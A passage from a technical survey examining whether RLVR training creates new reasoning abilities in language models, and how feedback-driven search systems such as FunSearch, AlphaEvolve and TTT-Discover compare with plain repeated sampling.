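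Some gains and losses occur by chance. If a question has a success rate of exactly 1/n under both models, each model has a 63% chance of solving it within n samples, so the question counts as a gain 23% of the time and as a loss 23% of the time. Because chance produces gains and losses equally often, a split of 48 to 175 is much too uneven to come from chance alone.

The raw counts make discovery look rarer than it is, because the starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, three times as many as it had failed. The trained model failed 7% of the questions the starting model had solved, and solved 6% of those it had failed. Wu and colleagues note that a strong starting model leaves little room for discovery.

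The counts also leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles on which ProRL had trained. The paper reports those separately, for the first version of the model. The largest number of attempts varied by puzzle:

| Puzzle | One attempt: starting model, trained model | Many attempts: starting model, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12%, 96% | 100%, 100% (2,048 attempts) |
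| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0%, 88% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
| Boxnet | 2%, 10% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Counting legs | 4%, 28% | 40%, 30% (1,024) |
| Family relationships | 14%, 84% | 100%, 88% (1,024) |

On hard graph colouring, the trained model scored nearly as high in one attempt as the starting model did in 2,048 attempts with a perfect checker. That is very useful in practice, though by this test training added no new solutions. The 20-vertex puzzles show how much this conclusion depends on the number of attempts allowed. The starting model scored 0.1% with four attempts, 25% with 128 and 90% with 4,096, so a test that stopped after a few attempts would have made the trained model's ability look new.

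Part of the difference arose because the starting model often gave its answers in a notation that the checker didn't accept, whereas ProRL had learned the expected one. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more lenient before counting. They suspect that some of the remaining gains come from better formatting.

Training also makes the final answers less varied. Across 32 attempts per maths question, the entropy of ProRL's final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, roughly equivalent to going from four equally common answers to two. Its choice of individual tokens became slightly more varied, so the model worded its solutions in more ways even though it reached fewer different answers. Best-of-n on a trained model is therefore likely to start with a better first answer but gain less from the other n − 1.

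### Learning from worked solutions

To test whether all training causes losses, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset. One copy learned through supervised training, which imitates worked solutions, and the other through DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per question, the supervised copy solved at least as many questions as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO copy solved fewer than the starting model on four.

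On Minerva, the DAPO-trained model led at one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. At 256 attempts, the supervised copy scored 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and the DAPO-trained model 55.1%. On a set of olympiad problems, supervised training gained 49 questions and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61.

The comparison shows that this model could learn from this dataset without a net loss. It doesn't show that imitation itself is better, because worked solutions contain information that a right-or-wrong mark does not. If a stronger model wrote them, the trained model is learning from another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found the same advantage in a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The trained model's pass@k was higher than the starting model's at every k. These results provide little evidence about imitating a model's own filtered answers, because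 that method adds no solutions from outside the model.

### Lucky guesses

Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries, and would almost certainly get it in 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied wrong answers is more likely to be right by accident. Since RLVR makes final answers less varied, a starting model could overtake a trained one at large k by luck alone.

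Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and propose a stricter measure. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if both its final answer and its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each piece of reasoning several times, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

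They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to K = 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the starting model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised them.

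Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had at least one sound solution. They also checked the hardest AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess, and found sound reasoning by the starting model on five of six problems and by the trained model on four of six. Six problems are too few to settle a dispute about AIME.

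One solution that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning shows how hard it is to judge whether reasoning is correct. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The starting model uses a valid formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. Depending on how strict they are, a judge could reject the solution for these errors or credit it for the formula.

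Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because few wrong programs pass a good set of tests. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models still overtook the trained ones on programming tasks. Wu and colleagues compared the first version of ProRL with its starting model on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, and found that it gained 10 problems and lost 21. Guessing therefore can't explain every case in which a starting model overtakes a trained one, although incomplete tests do let some wrong programs through.

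The stricter measure relies on a model as judge, which Wen and colleagues name as a main limitation. If 50 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it will accept at least one 64% of the time. Errors of this kind help the starting model, so they can't have created the gap. But a judge that rejects sound reasoning because it is terse or untidy could widen the gap. Wen and colleagues also found a smaller effect on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva. They attribute the Minerva result to its physics questions and free-form answers.

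Their theorem explains how a check on final answers can improve reasoning at all. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances of a right answer with sound and unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO weight of a sound attempt is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever sound reasoning is more likely to give the right answer. If 20% of attempts are sound, and 90% of those and 10% of the rest end in the right answer, the average weights are 1.46 and −0.36. Training then makes sound reasoning more common.

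But the theorem requires that some attempts in the group already be sound. It describes how training makes an existing ability show up more often, which is compatible with the view of Yue and colleagues. The two teams disagree about how often the starting model reasons soundly on hard problems. A gap that lasts to 1,024 attempts suggests that it seldom does on recent AIME problems.

### Problems with no observed success

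Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier pass@k studies trained on maths alone, where the starting models were already strong, and stopped too soon for real exploration. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained on many kinds of task for much longer. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL training also periodically replaced the reference model, so that the KL penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Each replacement allows the model to move further from the original, as repeated rounds of selection do.

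In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) credit ProRL with expanding what a model can solve on certain two-dimensional puzzles. *The Invisible Leash*, a later paper that shares four authors with ProRL, confirms gains on some puzzles but finds net losses on the standard benchmarks. The disagreement is therefore more about how common gains are than about whether they happen.

For a cleaner test, Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, which could not have been in any model's training data, and chose one family of problems, in which the program must accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Their starting model, with 4 billion parameters, made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. All 12,800 attempts failed, so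 its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

Ordinary GRPO failed because every attempt failed, leaving nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. Each step used 768 attempts, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a success would occur about once every 13 steps. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved the whole family of problems.

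Best-of-128 selection with the same partial scores would have returned a failing program, however well it ranked the candidates. The trained model got further because each round of selection changed what it generated next, and partial credit let the selector rank attempts before any was fully correct. This is strong evidence against the claim that RLVR can only make a model more likely to produce solutions it would already have produced within a few hundred samples.

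The starting model's failures on Manufactoria in Sun and colleagues' tests don't show that its probability of success was zero, since no finite run of failures can show that. On the dice puzzles that Wu and colleagues tested, ProRL's starting model solved 2% with eight attempts, 32% with 128 and all of them with 8,192. Sun and colleagues didn't take that many samples, so nobody knows whether a million attempts would have produced a correct Manufactoria program. The training still made a practical difference that sampling did not for anyone who has to pay for the attempts.

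But they also report that RLVR mainly sharpened existing skills on easier problems or with weaker training set-ups. In a second set of tasks, on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of familiar features, but mostly failed when the solution required a different kind of idea.

### Learning to combine skills

New abilities are often combinations of old ones, so several teams have tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine what it knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of text. The model first learned what each function does, and was then rewarded during RLVR for predicting the result of applying one function after another.

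The trained model could handle combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in its training. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Imitation training on the same data had none of these effects, which is the opposite of the result for supervised training on maths. One reason may be that Wu and colleagues counted questions with at least one success in 256 attempts, while Yuan and colleagues tested whether the model had learned a method that generalises.

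In a blog post on the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues argue that the curves cross only on tasks where the starting model already has a decent pass@k, so that little is left to learn. They also qualify their own claim, noting that RLVR on single functions improved the model on those functions but didn't teach it to combine them, whereas training on even simple combinations did.

That condition helps explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of maths skills separately, with no combined problems, and then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but usually failed to combine them, and their accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practice on single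 skills may not be enough for combined tasks, whereas practice on combined tasks improves the single skills too.

Results conflict on whether a model must see worked examples of combined skills before RLVR can improve its ability to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the model had seen worked examples of two-part chains, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without such examples, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with the string experiments, where reward alone was enough. Perhaps the string model occasionally produced a correct combination by chance and the other model didn't, but neither result shows this.

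Larger models also improved on longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after RLVR on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These accuracies are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the starting models would have caught up with more attempts.

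*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions instead of counting them. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a solution's shape depends on which operations use the results of others. Models trained by RLVR succeeded with more numbers than they had seen in training and with shapes they hadn't seen. They learned balanced shapes before lopsided ones and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes.

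Both sides can be right when a solution combines several steps. Suppose a solution has six steps, and the starting model gets each right 30% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 1,400 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 53% of the time. Each correct step was already common and became only three times as likely, but the complete solution became about 730 times as likely. At the level of individual steps, training concentrated existing ability. But someone who drew a few hundred complete answers from each model would probably find no correct ones from the starting model and many from the trained one, so the ability would look new.

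GRPO can learn from complete solutions only if the model generates some. The starting model would almost never complete a much longer solution, so it would have to learn the steps from shorter problems, partial credit or examples, as models did in the experiments that succeeded.

### Larger models and longer training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders can make these comparisons only when a developer has released both models. In Wu and colleagues' counts, the larger models lost less. The two 14-billion-parameter models kept 99% of their starting models' successes and had a net loss below 1%, compared with 5% for ProRL. Training methods, question sets and sampling budgets also differed, so size may not be the reason.

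The effect of longer training is also unclear. When Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two harder benchmarks, its pass@256 rose above the initial level partway through and then fell below it, so they would have reported an expansion if they had stopped near the peak. The Manufactoria experiment would have looked like a failure after 400 steps.

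Larger sampling budgets can also change which model solves more problems. Wen and colleagues cite a report by the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another RLVR-trained family, that its lead on LiveCodeBench v6 persisted up to 1,024 attempts. With 2,048 attempts per problem, Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version solved 83 of 131 problems and its starting model solved 84. The set-ups were not identical, but the results suggest that a lead at 1,024 attempts may disappear by 2,048.

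## Search systems that feed selected outputs back to the generator

RLVR is meant to improve a model on many problems. Some search systems instead work on a single problem, such as writing a faster program or tightening a mathematical bound, and need to succeed only once. Most of them put the generator's best earlier attempts into the next prompt without changing its weights. A few also train the generator during the search.

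### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for finding mathematical objects by writing programs that construct them. A person writes a scoring program and the skeleton of a solution, leaving one function for the generator to fill in. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

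1. It keeps a store of working programs and their scores.
2. It picks a few high-scoring programs and copies them into a prompt.
3. The generator writes a new version of the function.
4. The scoring program runs the new version and, if it works, adds it to the store.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, on a grid with three values per coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch's results as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with a language model.

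AlphaEvolve, the company's 2025 system, applies the same loop to longer programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used it, the user describes the problem and supplies a starting program, and several language models propose edits to the code. AlphaEvolve chooses which earlier programs to show the models based on both score and variety.

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems comes from Paul Erdős. It involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets and counting, for each k, the pairs with one number from each set whose difference is k. The problem asks how small the largest count can be as a share of n. Any valid construction proves an upper bound, so a short program can check the answer. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.380927 to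 0.380924. On another problem, the first autocorrelation inequality, it lowered the bound from 1.50973 to 1.5053, and a version released about six months later reached 1.50317.

Such a loop can outdo best-of-n with the same generator. Suppose the best program differs from a first draft by ten improvements, and the generator finds the next one in 1 of every 100 attempts. If the chances multiply, best-of-n would need about $10^{20}$ attempts to get all ten in one draft. A loop that stores each improvement and builds on it needs about 1,000. As in choosing at every step, the gain comes from many small selections, but here the selector only has to score complete programs. The score must rise with each improvement. If it stays at zero until all ten are in place, there is no basis for choosing which drafts to keep.

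### Four sources of improvement

A system like AlphaEvolve can beat the generator's first answer just by drawing thousands of samples, as best-of-n can. It can also gain from the selector's information, because the scores decide which programs go into later prompts. A single choice among 1,000 candidates supplies at most 10 bits of information. Choosing two of 1,000 stored programs for a prompt supplies up to 19 bits, and the loop makes such a choice every round.

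Outside examples, such as a known construction, a retrieved research paper or an expert's hint, are a third source because they contain information that neither the generator nor the selector produced during the search. The fourth source is a change to the generator's weights. Comparing a finished system with one answer from the generator mixes all four sources, and comparing it with best-of-n at the same n removes the first but leaves the other three mixed.

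### Switching the feedback off

Researchers can separate these sources further with an ablation, an experiment that removes only one component. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of this kind and compares it with a simpler evolutionary loop and with a version that has no evolution. This last version repeatedly samples from the generator using the same prompt and starting program.

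The test included circle packing, where the goal is to fit a given number of non-overlapping circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's packing. With 26, the plainer loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. But comparing versions by whether they beat a record can exaggerate their differences. AlphaEvolve's two published packings of 32 circles differ by only 0.06%, so a version could miss the record and still be nearly as good.

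*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tests which parts of the feedback matter. Its standard loop imitates AlphaEvolve by putting top-scoring programs and their scores in the prompt. Hiding the scores made little difference, but performance collapsed when the loop showed randomly chosen earlier programs instead, even with their scores included. So in this experiment the selector's information reached the generator mainly through the choice of programs. The collapse also means that putting earlier work into the prompt is not enough by itself.

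How a system presents earlier outputs to the generator also matters. In *ContextEvolve* (2026), which optimises systems code, separate language-model agents summarise earlier programs, pick examples and suggest a direction. Removing the agent that picks examples lowered the average score by 6.0%. Removing the summariser lowered it by 9.3%, to near the generator's single-attempt result. Without summaries, the prompt filled up with raw code and gave the generator too little usable information about what had worked.

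### Simple sampling on the same budget

These ablations come from papers that introduce a system, and the reduced versions may have had less tuning. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first samples repeatedly from a fixed prompt. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, draws a batch of programs, then for a few rounds shows the generator a random subset of those that ran successfully and draws another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs until the end, when it returns the best one found.

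All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, with $20 to spend on each of nine problems from AlphaEvolve's original set. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling on six. These are the best results on six of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's published figures for reference:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
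|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

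The two simple methods differ mainly in whether the generator sees earlier programs. Over all nine problems, sequential sampling did better on four, repeated sampling did better on two, and they tied on three. Feedback thus had a modest advantage, even though the earlier programs were unranked. This result is hard to reconcile with the collapse that *DeltaEvolve* found when it chose earlier programs at random. The loops and models were different, and sequential sampling at least leaves out programs that fail to run, but these differences may not fully explain the conflicting results.

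ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the cost, so some of the individual wins may be luck. Its design may also be poorly suited to small budgets. It often edits a program instead of rewriting it, which slows its early progress, and it works strictly in sequence, so an early choice can commit it to a poor line of search. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that these two features explain a clearer result on ten hard optimisation tasks, where each method produced 50 programs and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

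Repeated sampling did poorly in ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. It matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two of them, while sequential sampling did so in six. Seeing earlier attempts seems to help more when a task requires repeated fixes than when one good idea is enough.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes the strength of the simple baselines, arguing that they never consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain that Gideoni and colleagues tried, and that they do worse in three domains it tested itself. The table supports the first objection, since sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on only four of the nine problems, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. The Hill Sampling paper also proposes a simple method, which it says is competitive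 with the elaborate systems, so the two papers agree that much of those systems' complexity may be unnecessary. Gideoni and colleagues also cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on open mathematical theorems and found a very simple loop competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

### Searching with a noisy score

Mathematical bounds can be scored exactly, but in another experiment by Gideoni and colleagues the score was only an estimate. The systems designed scaffolds, which are programs that arrange several calls to a language model, to answer questions from the AIME competition. Each scaffold's score was its accuracy over three runs through a small set of questions. Every automated search chose a scaffold whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on new questions. The accuracy of a plain majority vote, which nobody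 had selected for its score, fell by about 5 points, probably because the new questions were harder.

Luck can account for most of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes about 60 runs through the AIME 2025 questions to reduce the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point. With three runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is. When the researchers re-tested the chosen scaffolds ten times, the one from ShinkaEvolve beat the one from repeated sampling in 49% of comparisons.

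Feeding such scores back to the generator can make the problem worse, because later programs are then based on one that scored well by luck. The recommended remedy is a cascade, in which every scaffold gets a cheap first test and the best fifth get a more thorough one. With a cascade and a more robust way of comparing results, repeated sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote among ten answers.

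### Information that people bring to the search

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, recommends an optimisation library and suggests putting circles in the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its published packing in all three runs with that prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that left out most of the advice. The samples are tiny. If the four successes had fallen at random among the six runs, all three runs with the default prompt would have succeeded 20% of the time. But it is plausible that the advice helped, and someone comparing two systems with different prompts could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for better search.

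How people formulate a problem can matter more than which search method they use. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large.

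*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how experts spent many months with AlphaEvolve finding out which constraints they had left unstated and which scores would lead it towards valid solutions. They changed the task as they learned from its failures. A discovery from such a project depends on selection by people as well as by the program, and a count of samples leaves out the people's contribution.

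A system can also look up outside information for itself. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) presents DeepEvolve, which adds a research step to an evolutionary loop, and tests the loop with and without that step. On a molecular prediction task, the starting program scored 0.791. The loop alone raised the score to 0.797, and the loop with research raised it to 0.815, a gain four times as large. On a circle-packing task, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without research and to 2.981 with it. The loop alone achieved about 90% of that improvement, presumably because the generator needed little outside information about packing circles.

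### Best-of-Better-N

Best-of-n can use outside examples in the same way. No selector can find a good answer if the generator hardly ever writes one, so *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) adds examples to the prompt before the generator answers. The method retrieves high-reward examples relevant to the request and has the generator rewrite them in the format and style the task calls for. With the rewritten examples in the prompt, the generator writes N answers and a reward model picks one. The rewriting keeps the useful content of an example without leading the generator to copy an unsuitable format.

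Suppose a good answer has a probability of one in a million under the original prompt and one in ten when the prompt includes a relevant example. The example multiplies the probability by 100,000, a gain of about 17 bits. A selector would need at least 100,000 candidates to achieve the same increase. A 95% chance of at least one good answer would take about three million samples from the original prompt, or about 30 from the prompt with the example.

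If the collection of examples contains a worked solution to a similar problem, the generator only has to adapt what someone or something has already found. This is useful in practice, but it makes success with retrieved examples weak evidence of what selection could have drawn from the generator by itself.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on safety alignment and mathematical reasoning with several generators. They report that it outperformed ordinary best-of-n at the same N and matched its results with a smaller N. Their reported accuracy of 88.7% on GSM8K and 54.4% on MATH500 depends on the generator as well as the method, so neither figure alone shows how much the method helped. Comparing single unselected answers with and without the examples can measure the effect of the examples alone, because at N = 1 the reward model has no alternatives to choose from.

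### Updating the weights during the search

In the systems described so far, anything learned during the search has to fit into a prompt. TTT-Discover, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also trains the generator on its own attempts, using reinforcement learning on the one problem it is trying to solve. A run has 50 training steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts in total, and costs about $500. The generator is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

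Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs one exceptional result. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt $a$ by

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{E[e^{\beta R(a)}]}$$

where $R$ is the reward and the average runs over attempts from the same starting point. Suppose 63 of 64 attempts produce a program that takes 2,000 microseconds and one produces a program that takes 1,900. With the reward set to the speed relative to the slower program, these earn 1 and about 1.0526. At $\beta$ = 60, the faster program has a weight of about 17.4 and each of the others 0.74. Training subtracts 1 from these weights, so it strongly reinforces the one better attempt and slightly discourages the rest. The system sets $\beta$ separately for each starting point, limiting how far the resulting distribution can move in KL divergence.

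TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions. It picks a stored solution $s$ to start from by the highest value of

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from $s$ has reached, $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store, $n(s)$ counts the earlier expansions of $s$ and its descendants, $T$ counts all expansions, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours solutions that the search has seldom expanded, so the search doesn't expand only the current best one.

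### The comparison with best-of-25,600

For each problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model. For the maths problems, they also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with the same number of samples. The last three rows cover two kernels, which are programs for graphics chips. One multiplies matrices as part of the protein-folding system AlphaFold, and the other is a component of DeepSeek's language models.

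| Problem | Better | Best human result | OpenEvolve | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| AlphaFold kernel, A100 chip (µs) | Lower | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
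| AlphaFold kernel, H100 chip (µs) | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| DeepSeek kernel, MI300X chip (µs) | Lower | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |

TTT-Discover beat the best of 25,600 independent samples in every row. The difference is largest for the AlphaFold kernel, where its program ran more than four times as fast as the best independent sample on both chips. That sample was also slower than the fifth-placed human entry. On the DeepSeek kernel, TTT-Discover's program was no better than the best human program. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the later version of AlphaEvolve has a better bound (0.9610) than TTT-Discover.

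Best-of-25,600 sampling, which uses no feedback, improved on the human bound for the Erdős problem by 0.000021, seven times AlphaEvolve's improvement. OpenEvolve did worse there than plain sampling, but its prompts grew so long that many of its answers were cut off, so its results are weak evidence of what feedback through the prompt can achieve.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) objects that the comparison does not match computation. Both methods use the same number of samples, but training on each sample takes extra computation. If training quadrupled the computation per sample, best-of-n could draw about 100,000 samples with the same total computation. For scores that follow a bell curve, this would raise the best score from about 4.1 to 4.4 standard deviations above average. That could matter on the maths problems, where the margins are tiny, but it probably wouldn't close a fourfold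 gap in running time.

A faster kernel can also be worse in other respects. The competition's organisers noted that TTT-Discover's AlphaFold kernels store intermediate results at lower precision, which is within the competition's tolerance but could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The timing program checked only that accuracy was within the tolerance, so selection favoured kernels that gave up accuracy for speed within that limit.

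### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Unlike best-of-25,600, TTT-Discover both reuses stored solutions and updates the weights. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of updating the weights. It compares a loop like FunSearch's, run on a frozen generator, with EvoTune, which adds reinforcement learning to that loop. Averaged over ten runs, EvoTune consistently came closer to the best possible solutions at 9,600, 16,000 and 22,400 programs, and in most cases its lead grew with the number of programs. The measure was the average quality of the 50 best programs, so it is stronger evidence that the search moved to a better region than that it found a better single program.

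Training can also narrow the search too early. In experiments on kernel-writing tasks, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* found that one or two training steps were best and that further steps made the model worse. At one learning rate, performance peaked at 55.0% after the first step and then declined. The paper suggests that long training suits problems with rare rewards, while training saturates quickly on tasks where nearly every attempt earns a score. But TTT-Discover's kernels also earned a graded reward for speed and kept improving over 50 steps, which fits this explanation poorly. Other differences may explain more, since *Surprisal-Guided Selection* used ordinary GRPO and 320 attempts in total, without TTT-Discover's store of earlier solutions or its special weighting.

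*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* reports that, in its settings, sampling programs from the unchanged model worked better than searching through weights by adding random changes, whether fixed or learned. The paper's own sampling method beat both. Random changes are cruder than EvoTune's reward-driven updates, so this result doesn't overturn EvoTune's.

### Results beyond the first prompt's reach

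The systems draw on the four sources in different combinations:

| System | Selector's information in later prompts | Outside information | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Yes | Human-written skeleton | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Expert formulations and hints | No |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | Only whether a program ran | Minimal prompt | No |
| DeepEvolve | Yes | Retrieved research | No |
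| Best-of-Better-N | Through the choice of examples | Retrieved high-reward examples | No |
| EvoTune | Yes | Problem set-up | Yes |
| TTT-Discover | Yes | Problem set-up and starting programs | Yes |

All of these systems also draw many samples. Without truncation, the generator gives each winning program some probability under the first prompt, so the practical question is whether sampling from that prompt would produce one in a reasonable time.

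Repeated sampling without feedback has matched or beaten some of AlphaEvolve's records. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it matched AlphaEvolve's bound on the uncertainty inequality for $20, and the best of 25,600 samples from gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős problem. A search loop was therefore not necessary for results of that quality. However, both models are newer than the Gemini 2.0 models that AlphaEvolve used, so these runs don't show that AlphaEvolve's own generator could have done the same without feedback.

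The AlphaFold kernel is the best candidate for a result beyond the original prompt's practical reach. Plain sampling fell far short of it with 25,600 samples, the same number TTT-Discover used, but this shows only that the success rate was probably below 1 in 8,500. If the rate were one in a million, a 95% chance of success would take about three million samples. These would cost about $60,000 at two cents each, which is roughly what the price of a TTT-Discover run suggests. Nobody who could get the kernel from TTT-Discover for $500 would choose to pay that much, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it.

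The bound of 1.50287 on the first autocorrelation inequality is a weaker case. None of the 25,600 independent samples reached it, but the best was within half a percent, and a larger sample or a better first prompt might close that gap. The gap is much larger for the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while repeated sampling reached 438. But AlphaEvolve's larger budget or the expert knowledge in its set-up could explain this difference as well as its feedback could. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models tend to build such arrangements from scratch instead of extending known ones, so a fair test would give repeated sampling the same starting construction.
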